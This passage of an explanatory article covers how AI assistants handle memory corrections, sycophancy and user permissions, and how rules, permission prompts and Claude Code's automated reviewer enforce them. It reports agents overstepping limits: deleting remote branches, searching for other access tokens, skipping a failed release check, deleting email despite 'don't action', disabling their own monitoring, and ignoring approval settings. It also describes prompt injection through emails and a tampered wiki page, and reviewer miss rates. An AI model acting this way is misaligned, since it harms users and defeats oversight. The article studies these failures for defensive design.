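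Finally, the assistant should confirm what it changed. The software should generate this message from the result of the database operation, because a model can say it will forget something that stays in the history, as Copilot did. A useful confirmation might read: "Changed 'likes steak' to 'doesn't eat beef'. This applies to all future suggestions. Two past chats still mention steak. Undo?"

### Stopping and undoing a task

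If an agent is archiving the wrong emails, the user needs to stop it before she corrects its memory. The software can check for a stop request before each tool call, but an action already under way may still finish. After stopping, the agent should show which actions it completed and which it never started. It should then make a new plan that accounts for the correction, because resuming the old one could repeat the mistake.

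Before each action, the software has to save what it would need to undo it, such as an email's original folder or a document's previous text. It can't recall a sent email, but it can wait a minute before sending one. It should also record why the agent took each action. If the agent archived 40 messages because of one false memory, the user can then restore all 40 together, and the software can offer to correct the memory. If the memory isn't corrected, the agent may archive similar messages the next day.

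An agent may also reverse a correction during the same task. In *SecondChance* (2026), agents using a plan for fixing errors later undid 13 of 84 corrections in one set of tool-using tasks, but only 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 in two others. In a separate test, the software made the correction itself and added it to the agent's history. This raised the success rate by 44.4 percentage points, but the agent still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A safer design would block changes to anything the user has restored until the task ends or she allows them.

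### How often corrections hold

Venkatachary says the user's prompt is often ambiguous when Gemini misses a correction. Google doesn't say how often Gemini misses corrections, so the best figures come from public benchmarks.

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests five memory abilities, including keeping up with changed facts. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) used its questions on this ability to test gpt-5.4. The model was 92% accurate with the whole history in its context, but 77% when it had to rely on limited notes it kept itself. Patel concludes that the main difficulty is maintaining the notes, since the model could understand the updates when it saw them.

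These scores may be generous. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reproduces *LongMemEval*'s grading instructions, which accept an answer that repeats old information as long as it gives the updated answer too. The benchmark in Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), *From Recall to Forgetting*, deducts points for outdated facts:

score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*))

Here *P* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and avoid two outdated ones. If it includes all three but also one outdated fact, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With both outdated facts, it would still score 0.6, so a team should report the number of repeats separately. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 recommendation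 errors by the best memory system and found that outdated memories had caused 16.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice changes that users imply without stating, such as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In cases like the Portland example, where a new message implied a different value for the same fact, it recognised that the old value was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly. The model acted on the change in 71% of ordinary requests affected by it, such as a request for a plan. When a question assumed that the old fact was still true, the model noticed the problem only 30% of the time.

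Chao and colleagues then built a memory system that keeps, replaces or retires related memories, or marks them as uncertain, each time a new message arrives. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on direct questions and prompts containing false assumptions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with this system scored only 32% and 43% for the two types of change tested, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%.

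Assistants handle requests to forget something less well. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, found that no system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of 135 requests. The standard was strict, because a system had to resist several tricks for extracting the deleted fact and keep unrelated memories intact. One system deleted the user's street address without being asked. The systems were much better at replacing a fact, so a user who says "I've moved to York" is more likely to succeed than one who says "Forget where I live". With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, although trick questions often brought back the old one.

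Corrections can also fail within a single conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on complete requests and on the same requests revealed gradually by a simulated user. Performance was on average 39% lower with gradual requests across six kinds of task, and models often failed to recover from a wrong early guess. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to misunderstood intentions rather than a lack of ability, and they substantially reduced it with a method designed to address those misunderstandings. Both explanations suggest that, after several corrections, it could help for the assistant to combine everything the user has said into one complete request and start afresh.

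Some kinds of mistake are harder for assistants to fix than others. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave assistants real conversations in which an earlier answer had failed the user, and a model judged 42.9% of the new answers satisfactory. The rate was 54.8% for factual errors but about 33% for answers that were too long or badly formatted. Length and formatting problems made up over a third of the cases, so a test that covers only facts would miss much of what users complain about.

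### When the user is wrong

An assistant that accepts every correction will also accept false ones. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct engineering solutions and a student's claim that the work was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the correct work only 56.5% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect weak engineering knowledge, so the clearest cases of sycophancy are those where a model solved the problem correctly on its own and then rejected the same solution.

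Counting only these failures would reward a model that never changes its mind. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore measures both how often a challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information caused only the first kind of change. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering, which may explain why the two papers' results differ. An assistant should therefore check a disputed fact before it agrees or disagrees.

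A false claim does more harm once it enters memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents with simulated users, who made dubious claims and then asked related questions in a new chat. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they had not. Agents may have been more likely to save the claims they would have repeated anyway, but the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact.

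Retracting the claim in conversation helped less than correcting the note. With one model and agent, retracting it in the chat cut failures from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to edit or delete the note cut them to 30.3%. Firmly instructing the agent not to save such claims worked about as well as editing the notes afterwards.

To avoid both kinds of failure, an assistant can treat a correction according to what the user is in a position to know:

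- **Her own preferences.** The assistant should accept the change without argument. If she says she dislikes golf, photos of her at a golf course don't prove otherwise.
- **Facts about her life.** It should normally accept these too, but mention any record that conflicts. If she says her flight is at 11:40 and the booking says 9:40, she needs to know before she leaves for the airport.
- **Claims about the world.** It should check them, and if it saves one at all, it should record it as something the user believes.

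Even a genuine preference may not apply to other people. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a user who helps others organise their homes says that throwing things away is never right. The agent saves this as a preference and later puts it into a guide for her clients, who need sound advice about clutter even if she chooses to keep everything she owns.

*FIGS* (2026) found that telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, but made seven of them colder towards users. Applying the instruction only to factual claims should avoid some of this coldness, since the assistant has no reason to dispute someone's taste.

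### Testing whether a correction lasts

A team can test whether corrections last by giving its assistant each fact in two test accounts and correcting it in only one. After a wait, the team asks about the fact in different words in both accounts and counts how often the old version returns in the corrected one. If the assistant never uses the fact in the uncorrected account, it probably never stored it, so the fact's absence from the corrected account doesn't show that the correction worked. Xie and colleagues use paired conversations for the same reason.

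Suppose the team plants 60 facts and the assistant uses 50 of them in the uncorrected accounts. The team corrects each of these 50 once, then asks about them in new conversations on the same day and a week later. For a user who has moved from Leeds to York, the invented results might look like this:

| Question | Old fact returns, same day | Old fact returns, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| "Which city do I live in?" | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
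| "Find me a dentist nearby" | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| "Which Leeds gym is closest to my flat?" | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The old fact returns in 59 of 300 answers, or about 20%. But if only 27 of the 50 corrections hold in all six answers, 46% have failed at least once. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses a similarly strict measure for agents, counting a past mistake as avoided only if the agent succeeds every time it is given the task again. With 50 corrections, a success rate of 54% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the team would need more tests to detect a small improvement.

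The team should also check that a correction leaves related facts unchanged, such as the user's job and diet, and include some false corrections to see how many the assistant accepts. For deletions, the team needs to inspect the stored records as well as the answers because, as *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) points out, an assistant that says it doesn't remember something may only be avoiding the subject.

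The logs can then show why each correction failed. In this example, the assistant might have failed to save the correction in 21 of the 59 cases, saved it but failed to retrieve it in 12, and retrieved it but ignored it in 26. Better search would help only with the 12 retrieval failures.

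## Deciding what the user has permitted

An assistant with an accurate memory can still do something its user never allowed. The inbox assistant may know that its user dislikes promotional email, deletes it by hand every Sunday, and wants a tidy inbox before her trip. But she has only given it permission to read and archive, and that explicit permission outranks anything the assistant infers.

### Three inferences behind one action

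When an assistant receives a request, it usually has to infer what the user wants, which object she means, and what she has authorised it to do. In the inbox example, she wants to get through her email quickly. She means the messages that count as newsletters, and she has authorised the assistant to archive them.

Only a user's instructions or settings can show that she has authorised an assistant to delete a message. Her habits show what she wants, and an unsubscribe link suggests that the message is a newsletter, but neither shows that she has permitted the deletion. Similarly, a neighbour who is certain that a woman would lend him her car doesn't have permission to take it until she gives it.

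Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user would want each of 300 promotional messages deleted. If it deletes them all, it will delete an average of three that she wanted to keep. If its errors are independent, the chance that it deletes at least one of these is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A better model would make fewer of these errors, but it still wouldn't have her permission. She may want the messages gone but prefer to look through them first, or her employer may require her to keep them.

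The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user having difficulties with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own, even though the user clearly wants the problem resolved.

Explicit permission is also more practical because a log can show what the user said, and she can withdraw it. If a permission exists only as a model's prediction, she may not know there is anything to withdraw.

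### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Higher levels override lower ones, and within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. The table gives the levels in the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec, with invented examples for most of them. OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its release notes list no changes to the authority levels or the scope of autonomy.

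| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Work within an agreed scope of autonomy |
| System | The Model Spec or OpenAI's system messages | A rule for users under a certain age |
| Developer | The maker of the application, or a default in the Spec | "Never delete mail from company accounts" |
| User | The person typing, or a default in the Spec | "Archive my newsletters" |
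| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | An email that reads "Forward this to all your contacts" |

OpenAI's defaults apply when nobody has given an instruction. Context can override guideline-level defaults, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI explains that requiring an explicit instruction keeps these changes from going unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to permission to act, since a user will notice swearing immediately but may not notice deleted mail for weeks.

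The rule about scope is stricter than either kind of default. The user decides what the scope contains, but neither she nor the developer can tell an agent to work without one, because the rule is at root level.

The lowest level matters a great deal for an assistant that reads email. If a message contains the words "delete all earlier messages", the assistant should treat them as information about the message, not as an instruction. Users can delegate authority to a text, for example by asking the assistant to follow the steps on a company's internal wiki page. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also let models treat some tool results as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to apply routine security updates by following a wiki page, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers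 to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should still check with her before going further, because she had no idea that the page contained this step.

Memory needs its own rule because the Spec describes the model, while OpenAI treats memory as a feature of the surrounding product. The safest choice is probably to give a stored note user-level authority if the user said it and no authority if the model inferred it.

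### The London trip as a scope record

A scope of autonomy defines what an agent may spend and access, which sub-goals it may pursue, and when it must pause for approval. Sometimes the product's design sets the scope, as when a programmer turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically. For a complex task, the user and the agent can agree on the scope in conversation.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London for 15–18 March. She wants flights from San Francisco, ground transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf, all booked through her saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant summarises the trip, adds a budget and a deadline, and asks whether the details are right.

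OpenAI suggests storing a scope in a partly structured record, with fields for the tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on the tools and other details. Filled in for this trip, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Flight, hotel and ground transport bookings through her saved travel account | She asked for this |
| `latest_time` | 24 hours after she agrees | The assistant proposed it |
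| `max_cost` | $4,000 in total | The assistant proposed it |
| `tool_constraints` | Fly from San Francisco, arrive in London on 15 March and return on 18 March; hotel near Canary Wharf for three nights | She gave the places and dates |
| `additional_details` | Non-stop flights preferred | The assistant assumed it |

The budget, deadline and flight preference began as guesses, and her "yes" to the summary makes them explicit. The software should therefore save the summary with her reply. The summary also gives her a chance to notice a problem with the dates. Flights from San Francisco usually land in London the next day, so she would have to leave on 14 March, a day she never mentioned.

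Suppose the cheapest suitable bookings come to $4,150. The agent has to ask her, even if it is sure that her company would pay the extra $150. OpenAI allows no exceptions to the agreed scope, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. If no non-stop seats are left, the agent can book a flight with one stop, because she agreed to "non-stop" as a preference. If the software had stored it as a constraint, the agent would have needed to ask. A team building such a record should keep preferences and constraints in separate fields.

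Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope, so it can't treat her agreement in March as permission for a trip to Berlin in May. The agent always needs explicit authorisation for some activities, including deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents (further agents that do part of the work). Any sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including an order to stop.

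If a permission has named fields, ordinary software can check a price or a deadline without relying on the model's judgement. This helps because OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. A narrow scope also limits the damage an agent can do, but one that is too narrow makes the user approve trivial actions, and they may start approving everything automatically.

### Side effects inside the scope

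An agent can stay within its scope and still cause harm, so OpenAI has a separate root-level rule on side effects. These include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, and opening a web address that contains private data. The agent should do no more than its goal requires and avoid unexpected, lasting harm that the user may not have meant to allow. It should prefer actions it can reverse itself to ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it can make a backup or do a dry run, which changes nothing. On the London trip, it could check that a hotel room is available before it pays for the flights.

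OpenAI also gives an example in which a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to offer to archive the promotional emails even though she explicitly asked to delete them.

Offering to archive the emails is consistent with putting explicit permission first, because the user authorised the assistant to delete only promotional emails, and it has to infer which ones those are. An airline's message headed "Your trip is coming up" could be an advertisement or a booking, so the assistant may select emails she didn't mean. It also leaves the decision to her by waiting for her reply. If she then writes "No, delete them", it should delete them.

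### What Anthropic and Microsoft require

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, leaves more to the model's judgement. It distinguishes three kinds of principal, or party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Claude should usually trust Anthropic most and users least, but this order isn't strict.

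Operators can't give users more authority than the operators themselves have. Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock a behaviour than with instructions that restrict one. For example, Claude can follow a request for more caution even if it can't verify that the operator sent it, because it would follow the same request from a user.

Other agents may also pass on approvals to Claude. When Claude directs a subagent, it should treat whatever the subagent sends back as information, not as instructions from a principal. So if a subagent writes "The user has approved the deletion", Claude has a report of her approval, and it would need to find the user's own message or ask her before relying on that report.

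The subagent is less able to tell what the user has permitted, because it treats the agent above it as its operator or user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, notes that a task can look fully authorised to a subagent even if the user never asked for it. Claude Code therefore checks tasks when one agent hands them to another. OpenAI addresses the same problem by requiring subagents to work within the original scope.

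Claude's constitution generally favors good judgement over strict rules. It says the case for rules is stronger when errors would have severe consequences, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Both conditions apply to permission for irreversible actions, so even by Anthropic's reasoning there is a good case for a written scope like OpenAI's.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on human control and will guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

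Under Microsoft's rule, the model stops and the user can decide whether to change the rule, so the model doesn't have to predict whether she would approve of a workaround. But a badly written rule will block harmless tasks until someone corrects it. Microsoft released the draft before using it in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

### Three cases from Anthropic's log

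Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In these cases the agents were trying to help, but each made at least one wrong inference.

A user asked one agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, which can be stored on the programmer's own computer or on a remote server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user probably did want less clutter, but might have meant only local branches. The agent's most serious mistake was to treat a vague request as permission for an irreversible deletion on a remote server. Showing the user the list of branches and asking before deleting any would have avoided these problems.

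Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster, a group of linked computers. The agent understood the request and had explicit permission to cancel the job, but it didn't know which job the user meant. It wrongly inferred that it was the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The permission covered only the user's own job, and the one the agent chose could have belonged to someone else. If the system recorded who owned each job, the agent might have found the right one without asking.

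A third agent got a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings files for other access tokens, which work much like passwords. Anthropic's general description of overeager agents also includes the next step, using a credential the agent happened to find. Such an agent may be right about what the user wants, and the token may open the right system, but its owner may have created it for a different task. The agent wrongly assumes it is authorised to use any access it can get.

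Microsoft's rule would clearly apply to another example from the log. An attempt to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Under the rule, the agent should have reported the failure and stopped.

Even a model that only reviews an agent's actions can misread permission. Claude Code's automated reviewer is told to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question. Yet in most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger and then accepted as permission a statement from the user that didn't cover the action. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) doesn't mention force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't extend to the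 next similar one. Because the reviewer had already recognised the danger in these cases, teaching it to recognise more dangers would not fix the errors.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Filling in, narrowing and widening

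An assistant that needed explicit permission for everything would be of little use. The request "Book a hotel near Canary Wharf" doesn't specify a room, a cancellation policy or whether the assistant may accept the website's terms. OpenAI accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical, and Anthropic criticises unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

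An assistant can be useful without inventing permissions if it treats inference in a particular way. Inference may fill in details inside the scope and may narrow the scope, but it may not widen it. Let *P* be the set of actions the user has permitted and *W* the set of actions the assistant infers she wants. The assistant may carry out the actions in

*P* ∩ *W*

which means those that belong to both sets. Archiving a shop's newsletter is in both, so the inbox assistant does it. Archiving her hotel confirmation is in *P*, because she allowed archiving, but she would hardly want it out of sight the day before she travels. The assistant leaves it where it is. Deleting junk mail may well be in *W*, but it isn't in *P*, so the assistant has to ask first.

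An assistant may use inference to narrow the scope of a permission but not to widen it, because if it widens the scope wrongly, it may do something the user can't reverse. When a scope that is too narrow leaves work undone, she can tell the assistant to continue, but she has to know what it left out. Anthropic likewise objects to a model doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user.

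A critic could reply that an assistant must itself infer whether it is filling in the details of a permission or widening it. If a user asks it to book a hotel, for example, it has to infer whether she also permitted it to pay. OpenAI limits an assistant to goals that the instructions state or logically require, which seems to cover payment. But an agent could justify using an access token it found in the same way, by claiming that it couldn't finish the task otherwise.

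One way to draw the line is to let the assistant take necessary steps using only access the user has already given. Paying through her saved travel account then counts as filling in, while paying with a card number found in her email counts as widening. If a case is still unclear, the assistant should treat an action as outside the scope if she couldn't easily undo it. This still takes judgement, but it is usually easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether someone would have consented to it.

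This rule will still be needed as models improve. They will probably get better at working out what a user wants and which objects she means, but whether she has authorised something will still depend on what she has said or the permissions she has set. OpenAI argues more broadly that a clear framework becomes more important as models grow more capable and act more independently.

### An emergency and two outdated rules

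Suppose the inbox assistant finds an email from an airline while the user is asleep abroad. Her flight home is cancelled, and she has one hour to claim a free seat on another. She doesn't answer the assistant's messages. She would almost certainly want the seat, and the assistant could rebook on the airline's website, but she has never allowed it to change bookings.

Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant must not rebook. It can alert her through every channel it has permission to use and have the details ready for her to approve. Askell and Carlsmith leave slightly more room for independent action. They discuss a model that discovers evidence of a massive fraud during a task, and reserve such action for cases with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes, a standard that a missed flight wouldn't meet. Even in those cases, they prefer cautious steps such as raising concerns or declining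 to continue.

The same reasons for caution apply here. The assistant often lacks the wider context, so it may not know that the user has already rebooked by phone. It can't always verify a claim, and someone may be deceiving it. If urgency could give the assistant new permissions, attackers would write urgent emails. The assistant could also repeat a mistake with many users.

Still, if the email is genuine, she may lose her seat because the assistant followed the rule. She can avoid this by giving permission in advance: "If my flight is cancelled and I don't reply within 20 minutes, take the first free alternative." A travel assistant could offer this option when they agree on what it may do. Giving information is different because it doesn't require the assistant to act on her behalf. Anthropic wants Claude to refer users to emergency services when there is a risk to life, whatever the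 operator has told it.

An old permission may no longer match what the user wants, even if she never withdrew it. Suppose that in January, when she was happy in her job, she told the assistant to delete all emails from recruiters. In September, she asks it for help with job applications. She probably no longer wants those emails deleted.

The assistant should pause the deletions and tell her why: "I've stopped deleting recruiters' emails because you're applying for jobs. Should I start again?" Her explicit words still take priority over its inference, because the pause lasts only until she answers, and the assistant then does what she says. If she had asked it to archive the emails instead, it could continue and ask later, since she could easily get them back.

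A prohibition should last until the user removes it, however old it is. If a user told the assistant to leave her landlord's emails alone and has since moved out, her reason for the ban may be gone. The assistant should still obey it, because treating it as expired would widen what the assistant may do. Permissions, by contrast, can safely have an expiry date, as OpenAI requires for scopes.

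## Enforcing permissions with rules, prompts and automated review

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting messages anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

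A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it keeps running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, called this a "rookie mistake".

Yue's instruction was only text in the model's context. It influenced what the model tried to do, but apparently no software checked for her approval before running a delete command, so her email was unprotected once that text was gone.

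Software can enforce permissions after a model requests a tool call and before the call runs. It can apply a standing rule, set in advance, to allow, deny or ask about a class of actions. It can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a single action. Or it can use automated review, in which a model makes that decision in the user's place.

### How Claude Code applies rules

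Claude Code has a detailed and well-documented rule system. Anthropic states that the program enforces these rules, not the model, so nothing in a prompt can change what they allow. When the model requests a tool call, Claude Code takes these steps:

1. It checks the deny rules. If one matches, it blocks the call.
2. It checks the ask rules. If one matches, it shows the user a permission prompt.
3. It checks the allow rules. If one matches, it runs the call without asking.
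4. If no rule matches, the session's permission mode decides. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

The first match in this order wins, even if a later rule is more specific.

Suppose the inbox assistant runs on Claude Code and reaches the mail service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Claude Code names each MCP tool after its server and function, as in `mcp__mail__archive`. The user allows the tools for searching, reading and archiving, and sets `mcp__mail__delete` to ask and `mcp__mail__forward` to deny.

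| Tool call | Deny rules | Ask rules | Allow rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a shop's newsletter | No match | No match | Match | Runs |
| Delete an advertisement | No match | Match | Not checked | The user sees a prompt |
| Forward a message to all her contacts | Match | Not checked | Not checked | Blocked |

The model would rarely request the third call, because Claude Code removes a tool from the model's context when a deny rule names the whole tool.

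Suppose she then allows `mcp__mail__*`, which covers every tool on the mail server. Deleting still triggers a prompt and forwarding is still blocked, because Claude Code checks the rules for those actions first. But the assistant can now use any other mail tool without asking, including tools the mail service adds later, so it is safer to allow tools by name.

These rules are in a settings file, so compaction can't remove them. An ask rule covering the commands that Yue's agent used would have triggered a prompt before each one, whatever remained in the model's context.

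Claude Code applies restrictions more readily than permissions. If the agent joins several commands, every part must be allowed for the whole to run without a prompt, but a deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any part. If a downloaded project includes its own rules, the deny and ask rules apply immediately, while the allow rules take effect only after the user has seen them and chosen to trust the folder. This applies the same principle as letting inference narrow a permission but not widen it.

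These rules can't express everything a user might want. "Leave anything from my landlord alone" depends on who sent a message, but an archive request may contain only an identification number. Claude Code's settings files also don't accept rules about the details of an MCP call. A developer can instead write a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it, approve it or force a prompt. The hook could look up the sender and block the call if the message is from the landlord. A hook's approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

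Permission prompts can also create rules. When a user approves a shell command in Claude Code, she can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for future sessions in that project. This option appears only if the prompt can show everything the rule would permit. If she refuses the command, she can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal before it continues. If she doesn't add one, the agent usually stops and waits for her.

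### Rules from the user and rules from the agent's author

Docker makes software for running agents, including ones that other people wrote and published. Both the user and the agent's author can write rules, and Docker's *Permissions* explains whose rules take priority.

Docker's software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule. Under the careless setting from the inbox example, which allows every mail tool and asks about deleting, Claude Code would show a prompt, while Docker's software would delete the message. A team that copies rules from one product to another should therefore test what happens when they overlap.

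If no rule matches, the result depends on the session's safety mode. Under "strict", the software asks about every call. Under "autonomous", it runs every call. An author can make "autonomous" the default for an agent, but any preference the user has set takes priority.

The user also overrides the author's ask rules by choosing a more permissive mode. This makes sense, because the author was only suggesting when to check with her. But the software treats ask rules in the user's own general settings the same way. If she writes "ask before deleting" there and then chooses "autonomous", the software deletes without asking. Only an ask rule she sets for the session always produces a prompt.

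Deny and allow rules both apply no matter who wrote them, though a matching deny rule overrides an allow rule. This is safe for deny rules because they only restrict the agent. Allow rules are riskier because a stranger who publishes an agent can include permission to delete mail, and the user may never notice. Docker advises people to review other people's configurations before running them. Claude Code's approach is better because it shows the user the project's allow rules and waits for approval.

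A product therefore needs to record the provenance of its rules as well as its memories.

### Constant prompts or hidden review

Most assistants give users less control than a settings file does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary by user. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

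They classified the systems by how users specify a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. For example, a user might write "Ask before deleting anything". A model could translate this into an ask rule for the delete tool, and ordinary code could check each call against the rule. Other systems give the user less control. Some predict a policy from the user's request instead of asking for one, and some have a model judge each action rather than using code.

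Twelve of the 21 proposals try to reduce users' work, mostly by accepting plain language or predicting what they would want. Eleven define policies with formal methods, such as labels that control where private data may go. Twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Five of the proposals don't require users to supply a policy. This saves users effort, but every permission is then inferred, so a predicted policy should only narrow what users have explicitly permitted.

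The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval so often that users might stop reading the prompts or to act with little user oversight. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and took actions without asking that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

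Sometimes a setting didn't do what its name suggested. Claude's chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log shows that the setting didn't guarantee a request for approval. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool completely.

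Automated review was more visible in Codex, where it was off by default and had its own switch. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have automated review for searches and a prompt for deletions. Michael and Roesner could examine these products only from the outside, and companies change them often. Their findings still suggest a simple test, in which a team chooses "ask" for a tool, makes a request that implies permission to use it, and checks that a prompt appears.

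### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented commercial system of automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an alternative to approving most actions by hand or turning off permission prompts. Anthropic says it is now the default mode for most interactive sessions.

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then approves most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, the reviewer. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code temporarily drops allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because commands matching those rules would never reach the reviewer.

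The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's own messages, which could persuade it that an unsafe action was safe, or the tools' output, where an attacker could hide instructions. But without that output, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent got that ID from a search or made it up.

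The review has two stages. First, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again in a slower second stage, where it reasons before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user can approve the blocked action from a list. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. If the reviewer fails to give a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

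Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "Wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until she lifts the limit, and the agent can't decide for itself that she has finished reviewing. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit disappears if compaction removes her message. Yue lost her instruction this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

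### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Error | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses real overreach | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses an artificial attempt to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

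The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged. It can correct a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage missed, so adding it lowers the rate of wrongly blocked actions and raises the rate of wrongly allowed ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because blocking one ordinary action in 12 would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

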